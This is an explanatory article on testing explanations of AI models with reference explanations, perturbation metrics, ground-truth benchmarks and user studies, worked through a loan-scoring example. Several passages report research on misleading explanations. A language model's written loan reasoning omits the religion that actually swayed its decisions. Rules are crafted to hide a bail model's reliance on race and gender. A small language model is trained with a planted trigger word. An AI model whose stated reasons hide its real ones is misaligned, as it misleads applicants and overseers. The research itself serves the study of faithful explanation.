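# Testing explanations of AI models against reference explanations and with non-expert users

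## What the two tests measure

An explanation of an AI model's output is information about why the model produced it. People ask for one when a model rejects a loan application or marks a post as abusive, but the most accurate models are usually too complicated for anyone to find the reason by inspecting them. Producing explanations is the work of a research field called explainable AI. Its researchers can check an explanation in two ways. They can compare it with a reference explanation, which there is already some reason to accept, and score how well the two match. Or they can give it to people and measure what they do with it or what they think of it.

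Neither test was routine a few years ago. In *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020), Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on models that process language and found that 32 had no standard evaluation or only an informal look at some examples. Twelve papers compared explanations with a reference, and nine tested them with people. Researchers test explanations more now, but they have not agreed on how to do it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats checking an explanation against the model as an open problem, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly and the available substitutes for observing it can disagree.

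### One loan, explained three ways

Suppose a lender uses a linear model with six features, the facts it receives about each applicant. For every feature the model takes the difference between this applicant's value and the average applicant's, and multiplies it by a fixed weight. The product is that feature's contribution, and the six contributions add up to the score. For one applicant they are:

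| Feature | True contribution |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 |
| Debt | −0.30 |
| Years employed | 0.15 |
| Age | 0.05 |
| Postcode | 0.02 |
| Phone type | 0.00 |

The total is 0.32. Say the lender grants loans from 0.50 upwards, so this applicant gets a refusal.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on one output. The table is a feature attribution. Because its numbers come directly from the model's arithmetic, it is also a ground truth, meaning a reference explanation known by construction to show what the model uses. Attribution methods are for models whose arithmetic nobody can follow, so they have to estimate these numbers. They might estimate 0.35 for income and 0.10 for phone type. For an image, the features are pixels, and the attribution is shown as a heatmap called a saliency map.

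A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example "with a higher income the loan would have been granted". In this case, that statement is true if the extra income raises income's contribution from 0.40 to 0.58. Average debt would also have led to approval, with a score of 0.62.

A written description gives the reason in words, for instance "the main reason was your level of debt". A person can write it, a program can produce it by filling in a template, or a language model can generate it as the reasoning before its own answer.

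Explanations of the same refusal can all be true and still emphasise different features. Income has the largest attribution, although it counted in the applicant's favour. Debt is the only feature that lowered the score, so a letter giving the reason for the refusal ought to name debt. The attributions also depend on the comparison, and most of them would change if the applicant were compared with a typical successful applicant instead of an average one.

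Lenders in the United States have to send such letters. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the rules, known as Regulation B, require reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". They find two purposes behind this requirement, discouraging lenders from discriminating and helping applicants correct an error or do better next time. The reasons can discourage discrimination only if they are the model's real ones, and to help applicants they must also be reasons that a lay reader can act on.

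### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists them as the two usual perspectives on evaluation. Faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a strict yes-or-no standard was useless because every explanation simplifies and so will fail somewhere. For example, an attribution that puts income at 0.38 is slightly off, while one that ranks phone type first is badly off.

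Even intelligent people are poor judges of faithfulness. If a second lender's model relied heavily on postcode, and applicants saw one explanation that named postcode and another that named income and debt, many would pick income and debt because they think a lender ought to look at those. To know which explanation was faithful, they would already have to understand the model, and then, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, they would not need an explanation. The same objection applies to a reference that people supply by marking the words or features they consider important. A good match with it is evidence of plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a companion paper by the same two researchers, calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because the explainer wants to be convincing and a convincing explanation is not necessarily correct.

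A participant may like an explanation and find it convincing but perform no better with it, so user studies separate subjective measures (satisfaction, trust) from objective ones (performance on a task). Jacovi and Goldberg warn that even better performance does not prove that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though none of the highlights show how the model reached its answer.

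The argument is sound for the task they chose, judging whether the model is right, but it is much weaker when participants have to predict the model's output. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and say what the model will output. Random highlights would hardly help anyone predict how the model responds to an altered text. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness in these terms: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Its test compares the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. In the loan case, knowing that debt counted 0.30 against the applicant lets someone work out what average debt would have done, which they could not do if they had heard only about phone type. A user study can therefore give evidence about faithfulness if participants are asked to predict the model's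 output. Better predictions support the explanation, but a lack of improvement is harder to interpret because participants may have misunderstood an accurate explanation.

### Scores without participants

An automatic metric is any score that a researcher computes without participants. Some metrics need a reference. In the loan example, a researcher can rank the six features by their estimated contributions and by their true ones, then calculate the rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. This requires a model whose true contributions are known. Written descriptions are even harder to score this way because, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* notes, they have no ground truth to compare with.

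Perturbation metrics don't require a reference explanation. The researcher removes or restores the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how the output changes. If an attribution ranked phone type highest, replacing this applicant's phone type with the average value would expose the mistake, because the score would stay at 0.32. Replacing income with the average would lower the score to −0.08.

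The researcher still has to decide which change counts as a good result, and in the loan example that choice reverses the ranking of two explanations of the same model. Under one published metric, comprehensiveness, an explanation does well if removing the features it names weakens the model's support for its decision. Removing debt lifts the score to 0.62 and overturns the refusal, so an explanation that names debt does well. Removing income makes the refusal firmer, so one that names income does badly. But a metric that counts any large change, up or down, as a good result ranks the income explanation higher, because removing income changes the score by 0.40 and removing debt changes it by 0.30.

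Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three established metrics: comprehensiveness; sufficiency, which keeps only the named features and checks whether the model still supports its decision; and infidelity, the squared error from using the attribution to predict changes in the score. They then rewrite eight metrics in one common form and find that they differ in which altered inputs they use, which responses they score highly, and how they combine the results. They conclude that the metrics measure different things and that better measurement would not make them agree, so someone has to say what the explanation is for.

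A linear model leaves out part of the difficulty because its features never interact. Shanklin and colleagues give an example where they do. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A missed payment adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values, a common attribution method, divide joint effects among the features involved, so each of the two interacting features gets 2. A letter with room for two reasons would therefore list the missed payment and the inquiries. That letter would accurately reflect how the method divides the score, but it would be a poor guide to what to change, because cutting back on credit use alone would remove all 4 points, more than fixing either of the listed problems.

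### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides the usual classification of these tests, which sorts evaluations by who takes part and how close the task is to real use.

In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do the real task or part of it. For the loan model, credit officers might review actual refusals with and without explanations, and the researcher would count the errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by people are an important baseline. This level gives the strongest evidence that an explanation works, but takes the most time and effort.

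Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, carry out forward simulation, or say what would have to change for the model to reach a different decision. Most tests with non-experts are of this kind. Loans are slightly unusual because the people who receive refusal letters are usually lay people. A study that tests such letters on lay participants therefore has the right readers, and differs from the real task only in that the loan application is invented.

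Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy for quality and involves no people. Comparison with a reference and perturbation metrics both fall at this level. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally-grounded evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, though they also allow it for immature methods and where experiments would be unethical. They want results at each level to inform the others, so that real tasks shape the simplified ones and proxy scores reflect performance in real use.

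Their scheme is about interpretability, the ability to present a model in terms a human understands. A typical proxy for it is sparsity, which means using few features. Faithfulness fits this scheme only in part. A rank correlation with the true contributions needs no participants, but it can't replace a user study because it measures something different. Their concluding rule, that the claim should match the type of evaluation, applies well here. A high correlation on the loan model supports the claim that a method recovers that model's contributions, but it doesn't show whether any applicant would understand the result.

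### Faithful but unusable, convincing but false

The most faithful explanation of a linear model is the model itself, with its weights shown. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how well lay people use such an explanation. For the first of four experiments, they recruited 1,250 people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Most participants had a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. All versions gave identical predictions for the apartments in the test, so only the presentation varied.

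People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. People who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than those who saw none. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it deserves some caution. Participants who saw the weights, all of which were accurate, were also less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced an unusual apartment, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments nearly eliminated this difference, which fits the researchers' view that participants had too much information to take in.

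The Court of Justice of the European Union has since taken a similar view in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract of €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The court held that the customer was entitled to a description of the principles "actually applied" that makes clear which personal data were used and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. It suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual.

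*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) demonstrates the opposite failure. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that openly used race and gender, then generated a short list of if-then rules as an explanation. The rules imitated the model's predictions but left out race and gender and included features that experts expect to see, such as previous time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw this explanation than when they saw the model's actual rules. Checking how often the rules reproduce the model's predictions may not catch the deception, because other features can correlate with race and gender closely enough to stand in for them. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead in this way while reproducing every prediction.

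A model's explanation can mislead without anyone intending it to. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of loan applications that differed in a single attribute. In one pair, that attribute was a sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, refused one application and approved the other. In its written reasoning, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the refusal and as tolerable in the approval. One reversal could be chance, but over 2,500 applications the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, only 12.4% of responses included religion among the stated reasons. The researchers did not ask anyone how convincing the reasoning was, but a loan officer who read either text alone would find an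 ordinary argument about debt and no sign that religion had made a difference.

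## Choosing or building a reference explanation

The loan model's own workings served as the reference, but few models are that open, so an evaluator usually has to get a reference from somewhere else. Researchers use four sources: models whose workings they already know, data they generate by a rule of their own, real data with a planted signal that an accurate model has to use, and human annotations of what matters. Human annotations can't establish what a model uses, so they are never a ground truth. The other three can provide one, but only under conditions that are easy to get wrong.

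### What produced the label and what the model uses

Suppose borrowers repay when their income is high and their debts are low, and that in one lender's records, high earners mostly live in a few postcodes. A model trained on those records could predict repayment well from postcode alone. If it did, an explanation that named postcode would be right about the model, but an evaluator who compared it with the real causes of repayment would mark it wrong.

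*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the correct relationships. The paper adopts the second notion. Faithfulness requires it, because an explanation should describe how the model makes its predictions even when the model is bad.

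High accuracy doesn't show that a model uses all the features in the reference explanation. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with two training images, one for each class. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the second had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. Either object was enough to tell the classes apart, so a benchmark designer might well have included both in the reference. The trained network reached 100% accuracy, and it did so again when given only the edge objects. Given only the central ones, its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. A faithful explanation would have left out the central object and so scored lower against a reference that included both.

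The two-image experiment is an extreme case and doesn't show how often this happens. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with 3,000 images of shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. When some objects appeared more often with certain backgrounds, an image network averaged 92.5% accuracy, compared with 86.2% when the backgrounds carried no information. The share of attribution on the object dropped from about 95% to about 50%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to rely on the background. They are probably right, but part of their evidence comes from the attributions they were testing. Swapping the backgrounds and counting how many predictions changed would have been an independent check, as separating the objects was in the two-image experiment.

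### One linear model, several references

An evaluator knows exactly what a linear model uses but still has to decide which number to call a feature's importance. The loan model, for example, adds 0.20 to the score for every $10,000 of income and 0.025 for every year of age. The applicant earns $60,000 and is 50 years old. The average applicant earns $40,000 and is 48, while a typical successful applicant earns $59,000 and is 46.

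| Measure of importance | Income | Age | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.20 | 0.025 | Income |
| Weight times value | 1.20 | 1.25 | Age |
| Contribution relative to the average applicant | 0.40 | 0.05 | Income |
| Contribution relative to a typical successful applicant | 0.02 | 0.10 | Age |

All of these numbers are correct. The weight is the effect of one more unit, so it depends on the unit. If the lender counts income in thousands of dollars, income's weight falls to 0.02 and age ranks first. Weight times value compares the applicant with someone whose income and age are both zero. The last two rows use more sensible comparisons and still give different results. Researchers call the point of comparison the baseline.

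Attribution methods for neural networks differ in the same way. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes, and on a linear model it equals the feature's weight. Another method multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, which on a linear model gives weight times value. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies it by the input's difference from the baseline. On a linear model, this gives the feature's contribution relative to the baseline. An evaluator who uses a linear model's weights as the reference therefore guarantees that the gradient will score best.

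Miró-Nicolau and colleagues come close to doing this in their test on tabular data. They used three features, each running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and a rule that assigned a positive label when a weighted sum of sine curves exceeded 0.6. They trained a small neural network on these labels. For the reference, they lowered one feature by one step and recorded how much the network's output changed. They see two advantages in this method: it needs no external baseline, and it keeps the altered input within the range of the data (except, presumably, when a feature is already at zero).

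Plain gradients scored 0.98 for similarity to this reference, where 1 is a perfect match. Integrated gradients, with zero as its baseline, scored 0.64. Plain gradients were almost certain to score higher, because the reference measures the effect of one small step down, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated gradients estimates the effect of moving all the way from the baseline, so its lower score is only weak evidence against it. The reference also depends on a choice of comparison, one step down, much as integrated gradients depends on its baseline.

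As with perturbation metrics, the choice of reference explanation depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant who asks how another $1,000 of income would change their score needs the weight on income, while one who asks why other people got loans needs a comparison with those people.

### Networks built by hand

Linear models are too easy a test to distinguish most explanation methods. When Lee and colleagues tested seven methods on a weighted sum, six had errors that rounded to 0.000. To create harder tests, researchers set a neural network's weights by hand so that they still know how it works.

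XAI-Units, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, pairs small hand-built networks with matching data. Each network has one behaviour that might cause problems for an attribution method, so the tests work like the small checks programmers run on separate pieces of software. In one network, certain features cancel others. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient's temperature: a normal reading usually suggests a lower risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. To obtain the reference, they replace inputs with a baseline, usually zero, and record the change in the output.

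Zero doesn't always work as a baseline. A heart rate of zero matters a great deal to a prediction, but replacing zero with zero changes nothing, so the reference explanation needs a different baseline. The method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value also fails here, because it gives every zero an attribution of zero. On the network designed to test this, that method had a mean squared error of 11.9, while five of the other six methods had an error of zero.

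The benchmark also exposed a fault in Captum, a widely used software library. One of the networks has features that can't affect its choice of class, so a method called DeepLIFT should assign them no importance. Captum's version instead produced an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a difference between that version and the original design. The error fell to zero once they applied the method at the right layer, with the normalisation step that its inventors recommend. Without a known answer to compare with, they could easily have blamed DeepLIFT itself.

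Zhang and colleagues built a model closer to an ordinary image classifier. One version has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. The model counts the pixels of each of several colours and reports the most common colour. Every pixel in a coloured patch affects the result equally, so the patches are the reference explanation. An explanation method fails if its overlap score with the patches is below 0.5.

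Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour, a grey that most people would take for black. Occlusion, which covers part of the image and records the change in output, also passed only with the true background colour. Both methods are guaranteed to give a background pixel a score of zero only if the baseline matches that pixel's colour. In a photograph, nobody knows which baseline colour is right, or whether there is one.

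Hand-built networks also differ from trained ones in ways that can raise or lower a method's error. In the cancellation test, all three gradient-based methods had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network but 0.060 to 0.108 on a trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that the hand-built network's design pushes the gradient to exactly zero, whereas training spreads the cancellation over many neurons. Where features interacted without cancelling, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients made no errors on the hand-built network and did worse on the trained one, although some of that error may have arisen because the trained network hadn't learned the rule exactly.

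For this reason Zhang and colleagues treat their environment as a sanity check. If a method is supposed to work on any network of a certain type, one failure on such a network refutes that claim. Passing is much weaker evidence that the method works in general, because their networks include no transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and they acknowledge that even their image networks don't fully resemble trained ones.

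### Data generated by a known rule

Another option is to train the model in the normal way but control the data. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a library for generating such data. The user chooses how the features are distributed, how strongly they correlate, and a rule that turns them into labels, such as a weighted sum with weights 0, 1, 2 and so on. The user can then train any model on the data.

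The weights in the rule describe how the labels were produced, but the trained model may have learned something else, so the weights may be the wrong reference. Liu and colleagues instead use the trained model's Shapley values. Computing these requires the model's average output when only some of the features are known. Real data seldom contain enough cases of every combination of feature values to estimate that average, but it can be calculated when the researchers define the data's distribution themselves.

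When features are correlated, there are two ways to take this average. Suppose a model's output is the applicant's income and the model ignores the price of their phone. Income and phone price are both measured in standard deviations from the mean, and their correlation is 0.8. This applicant is one standard deviation above the mean on both, so the output is 1.

The first, observational approach uses the statistical dependence between features. Someone who knows only the phone price would expect an income of 0.8, and so an output of 0.8. Shapley values average over the possible orders in which the features become known. If the phone price comes first, it gets 0.8 and income gets the remaining 0.2. If income comes first, it gets 1 and the phone price gets 0. On average, the phone price gets 0.4 and income gets 0.6, although the model never uses the phone price. The interventional approach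 treats the unknown features as independent of the known ones, so it gives income 1 and the phone price 0.

Liu and colleagues follow earlier work in calling the interventional version "true to the model" and the observational one "true to the data". They recommend the interventional version for explaining a refused loan, and the observational one for questions such as which genes underlie a response to a drug. They include both in their library but define its metrics with the observational one. An observational reference can credit features that the model ignores, so it isn't a ground truth about the model, even though the calculation is exact.

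The choice of reference affects which method scores best. For a neural network trained on features with a correlation of 0.5, SHAPR's attributions had a correlation of 0.93 with the reference, compared with 0.81 for SHAP's. Both methods estimate Shapley values, but SHAP assumes that features are independent, while SHAPR had the advantage of handling correlation in the same way as the reference. The calculation also takes a lot of computing time, because the number of feature combinations doubles with each new feature. Eleven features have 2,048 combinations, and thirty have over a billion.

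For images, designers often use a simpler reference, the object itself. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, placed six kinds of geometric shape on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background couldn't help a model tell the classes apart. Because their networks reached about 99% accuracy, the researchers took the shape's pixels as the ground truth.

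This is reasonable for the background, since an explanation that highlights much of it is almost certainly wrong about a network that accurate. It is less clear that the network uses the whole shape. Zhang and colleagues had already objected to such references in 2023, because a network might recognise a square by its corners alone. An attribution that marked only the corners could then be faithful and still match the shape badly.

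Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid that assumption by testing how the model responds to changes in the image. They build on FunnyBirds, an earlier collection of computer-drawn birds made up of separate parts. To find out how much the wings matter, they remove them, fill in the background and record the change in the model's output. The training images include birds with missing parts so that a bird without wings is not unusual for the model. Because the reference describes what the model does, it can be built even for a poor model, such as their classifier for sequences of measurements, which scored only 0.63 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy.

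Removing one part at a time can miss parts that matter. For example, a lender's model might approve a loan if either of two guarantors is good enough. If both are, removing either one changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero, although the approval depends entirely on them. A more basic objection, from Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, is that removing a feature and measuring the effect is itself an attribution method, so a test based on it measures how much other methods resemble that one. They made each of three methods rank first in turn by changing how the test altered the words in a sentence.

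They were criticizing perturbation metrics on real text, where nobody can say how a model should react to a sentence with part of it missing. FunnyBirds addresses the unfamiliar input by training on incomplete birds, but not the resemblance, which also helped the gradient in the tabular test.

### A signal planted in real data

Invented data may be too unlike real data, so some researchers add a signal to real data and check whether explanations pick it up. Making the signal match the class perfectly isn't enough, because the model may still use other features. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of dogs and birds backgrounds that matched the class perfectly, and used the background as the reference explanation. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that a model trained on those pictures did well with the background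 alone, but also with the animal alone, so it was unclear which it used on a complete picture.

Zhou and colleagues solve the problem by first breaking the link between an image's original content and its label. For example, to test whether an explanation reveals that a model relies on a watermark, they flip each image's label with some probability. If that probability is one half, the original content carries no information about the new label. They then add the watermark only to images whose new label is positive. A model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of 50%, so one that reaches 95% must be using it.

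If 70% of the labels stay the same, a model can reach 70% accuracy without the watermark. Accuracy above 70% then proves that the watermark contributes, but not how much, because the original content also helps.

They tried this on text, using 12,000 beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Nothing else in the text was related to the label. They then trained a model with an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight when combining the words into a representation of the review. People often read these weights as an explanation. The model classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, so the articles should have received nearly all the attention. They received 8.6%, close to their 7.9% share of the words. The average over 11 training runs was similar, at 10.3%.

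One possible reason is that the model mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention, so the weight on "beer" may partly reflect the "the" in front of it. That would explain how the model succeeds, but it wouldn't help a reader who assumes the highlighted words are the ones that mattered.

It is possible to pass the test. Zhou and colleagues also tried models that first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone. These models picked out the articles almost perfectly in all but one setting. They did worse when only the articles in one half of each review were related to the label, because they sometimes selected useless articles from the other half.

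Image explanations had similar problems. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species after adding a watermark, a blur or some other change to the images, and examined the 70 networks that reached over 95% accuracy. The best method, SHAP, should have placed close to 100% of its attribution on the altered region, but it placed only 69% there on average when that region covered 40% of the image.

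A model can recognise a negative image by its lack of a watermark, in which case an explanation that highlights the empty corner is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat every place where a change could have appeared in either class as part of the altered region. Earlier benchmarks often did not do this and so penalised correct explanations.

Lee and colleagues have since planted a signal in a language model by training a small version of Llama 3.2 to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They also made a second version that did so more reliably. On the more reliable version, deleting one piece of text at a time identified the trigger with a perfect score of 1.00, while integrated gradients scored 0.04. On the less reliable version, none of the five methods scored above 0.08. Some of that drop may be due to flaws in the methods. But if the trigger only partly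 controls the output, an explanation that attributes the output entirely to the trigger would be wrong, and the low scores are weak evidence against the methods. An evaluator should measure how well the signal controls the output before scoring any explanation.

A planted signal also may not provide the order of importance that a rank correlation needs. One article is enough to reveal a review's label, so the model may use the first "the" and ignore the rest. The reference therefore fixes the total attribution that articles should receive, but not how they should rank. The result also applies only to a model trained on altered data. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the test as a rehearsal. A hospital would train a model that is certain to rely on a watermark, check that its chosen explanation method finds the watermark, and only then apply the method to the model it plans to use. The hospital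 would have good reason not to trust a method that misses the watermark, but even a method that finds it could miss a subtler shortcut.

### Human annotations

Human annotations are often the most convenient reference, because they may already exist. Some film review datasets include a tag for each word, from very negative to very positive, and researchers compare these tags with a model's attributions. For images, they compare saliency maps with boxes people drew around objects.

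Annotators mark what would lead a person to the answer, but the model may have reached it differently. Ju and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions about reading passages. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, which got 65.7% of the answers right. When they deleted the questions, the model still gave the same answer in 64.0% of cases. People generally need the question, so an annotator would highlight words in it, but a faithful explanation of many of these answers would give those words little weight. The question did matter in the other 36% of cases, so the annotations would have been misleading for some answers and perhaps about right for others. An evaluator couldn't tell from the annotations which were which. Newer models also make decisions for reasons that few annotators would mark, such as the applicant's religion in the loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues.

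Ju and colleagues still see some value in the comparison. Many attribution methods work without any human annotations, so when their results agree with people's, the agreement may well come from the model's own reasoning. But Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work showing that some methods produce the same saliency map even when random numbers replace the network's weights. Such a map might match the outline of a dog simply because the dog has clear edges. Anyone using agreement with people as evidence about a model should therefore repeat the comparison with a randomised network. If the agreement is just as high, it doesn't depend on what the model learned.

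A better defence of human annotations is that evaluators sometimes want to measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, and plausibility depends on what people consider a good reason. For example, if a lender has established that two explanations of a loan refusal are both faithful, it could sensibly prefer the one closer to the reasons applicants would recognise.

Annotations serve this purpose only if the annotators are the kind of people who will receive the explanation, and if they mark reasons for the decision the model made. Credit officers may mark different reasons from the applicants, who receive the letter. Reasons for approving a loan don't help judge an explanation of why the model refused it. A match is still only indirect evidence, because an explanation can name the same features as the annotators and be worded too badly to convince anyone.

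### What each source supports

An evaluator can usually run the first check on a reference before computing any explanation.

| Source | What a good match supports | Check to run first |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | The method recovers the chosen measure of importance on this model. | State the measure and the baseline, and see whether another reasonable choice changes the order. |
| Hand-built network | The method can handle the behaviour built into the network. A failure refutes a claim that it works on all such networks. | Confirm that the software follows the method's published design, and train a network with the same behaviour for comparison. |
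| Data generated by a known rule | The method recovers what the trained model does on data of this kind, provided the reference comes from the model and not from the rule. | Change features one at a time and together to see which affect the output, and make sure the reference gives no credit to features the model ignores. |
| Signal planted in real data | The method can detect this signal in a model that depends on it. | Compare the model's accuracy with the highest it could expect without the signal, then remove the signal and see whether accuracy falls to that level. |
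| Human annotations | The explanation gives reasons similar to those people would give, which is evidence of plausibility. | Check that the annotators resemble the intended readers, agree with one another and marked reasons for the model's actual output. |

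## Scoring an explanation against the reference

Researchers use several numerical scores for how well an explanation matches the reference, and these can rank the same two explanations differently. The loan model is small enough to show why. The table lists the sizes of its true contributions, ignoring their signs, next to the sizes in three explanations of the same refusal.

| Feature | Reference | A | B | C |
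|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Debt | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Years employed | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Age | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Postcode | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Phone type | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Explanation A gives almost exactly the right values for the three large contributions but reverses the order of the three small ones. B has the small ones in the right order but halves income's contribution, putting it third, behind debt and years employed. Both correctly show debt counting against the applicant. C gives the right size for every contribution but shows debt counting in the applicant's favour.

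A is more useful than B for learning what mattered most to the score, but B has higher values on both of the usual rank correlations.

### Spearman, Kendall and Pearson

Spearman's rho compares ranks. The evaluator ranks the features from largest to smallest, once by the reference and once by the explanation, and takes the difference *d* between each feature's two ranks. With *n* features,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

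In A, age falls from fourth to sixth and phone type rises from sixth to fourth. The squared differences add up to 8, so rho is 1 − 48/210, or 0.77. In B, income falls two places while debt and years employed each rise one. The squared differences add up to 6, so rho is 0.83.

Kendall's tau looks at pairs of features. A pair is concordant if the reference and the explanation put the same feature first, and discordant if they put different ones first:

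τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Six features form 15 pairs. A has three discordant pairs, all among the small contributions, which gives a tau of (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. B has two discordant pairs (income with debt, and income with years employed), which gives a tau of 0.73. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) defines both coefficients this way.

Neither formula uses the size of the contributions. A would have had the same rho and tau if it had swapped income with years employed instead of age with phone type.

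Pearson's r uses the contributions themselves. If *x* is a feature's value in the reference, *y* its value in the explanation, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

This gives 0.99 for A and 0.77 for B. Rho is Pearson's r applied to the ranks, as *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) writes it, so the reversal comes entirely from replacing the values with ranks.

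Pearson's r can also miss errors, because it doesn't change if every value in an explanation doubles or rises by the same amount. An explanation that added 0.10 to each true contribution would credit phone type with 0.10 instead of 0 and still have an r of 1. One very large value can also determine r almost entirely. An evaluator who cares whether the values are right, and not just their pattern, should also report an error measure, such as the mean squared error.

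### Agreement on the top features

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what makes two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Twenty-one mentioned different top features, 19 a different sign, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order for particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score. The researchers turned these answers into measures. Most of them look only at the top *k* features, which the evaluator picks by absolute size. For the three loan explanations, with *k* set to 3, the scores are:

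| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | features in both top-*k* lists ÷ *k* | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | features in both lists at the same rank ÷ *k* | 3/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |
| Sign agreement | features in both lists with the same sign ÷ *k* | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | features in both lists with the same rank and sign ÷ *k* | 3/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 |
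| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs in the same order ÷ all pairs | 12/15 | 13/15 | 15/15 |

Pairwise rank agreement has no cut-off and covers whichever features the user selects, here all six. When there are no ties, it equals (1 + τ)/2, so reporting it alongside Kendall's tau (τ) adds no information.

Of the 25 interviewees, 24 said that values from different methods are not directly comparable. LIME fits a simple linear model to the behaviour around one input and returns that model's coefficients, whereas SHAP's values add up to the predicted probability. This is a good reason to use ranks when comparing two methods, but a weaker one when the reference is a ground truth, because the evaluator knows what the reference values measure and can ask whether a method is supposed to estimate the same thing.

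Rank agreement is very strict. An explanation that put phone type first and moved every other feature down one place would score 0/3, even though the rest of its order was perfect. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, applied these measures to a model of home equity credit with 23 features. SHAP's rank agreement was 0.03, slightly below the 0.05 that random numbers achieved, although its rho was 0.29 and the random numbers' was zero. None of this counts for much against SHAP, because the reference was the model's coefficients, which SHAP doesn't try to estimate. But the random numbers are useful for reading the other scores. They reached 0.50 on pairwise rank agreement and 0.15 on feature agreement, so a pairwise score of 0.60 is much less impressive than a rho of 0.60. (How easily a coefficient could arise by chance also depends on the number of features, and six is very few.)

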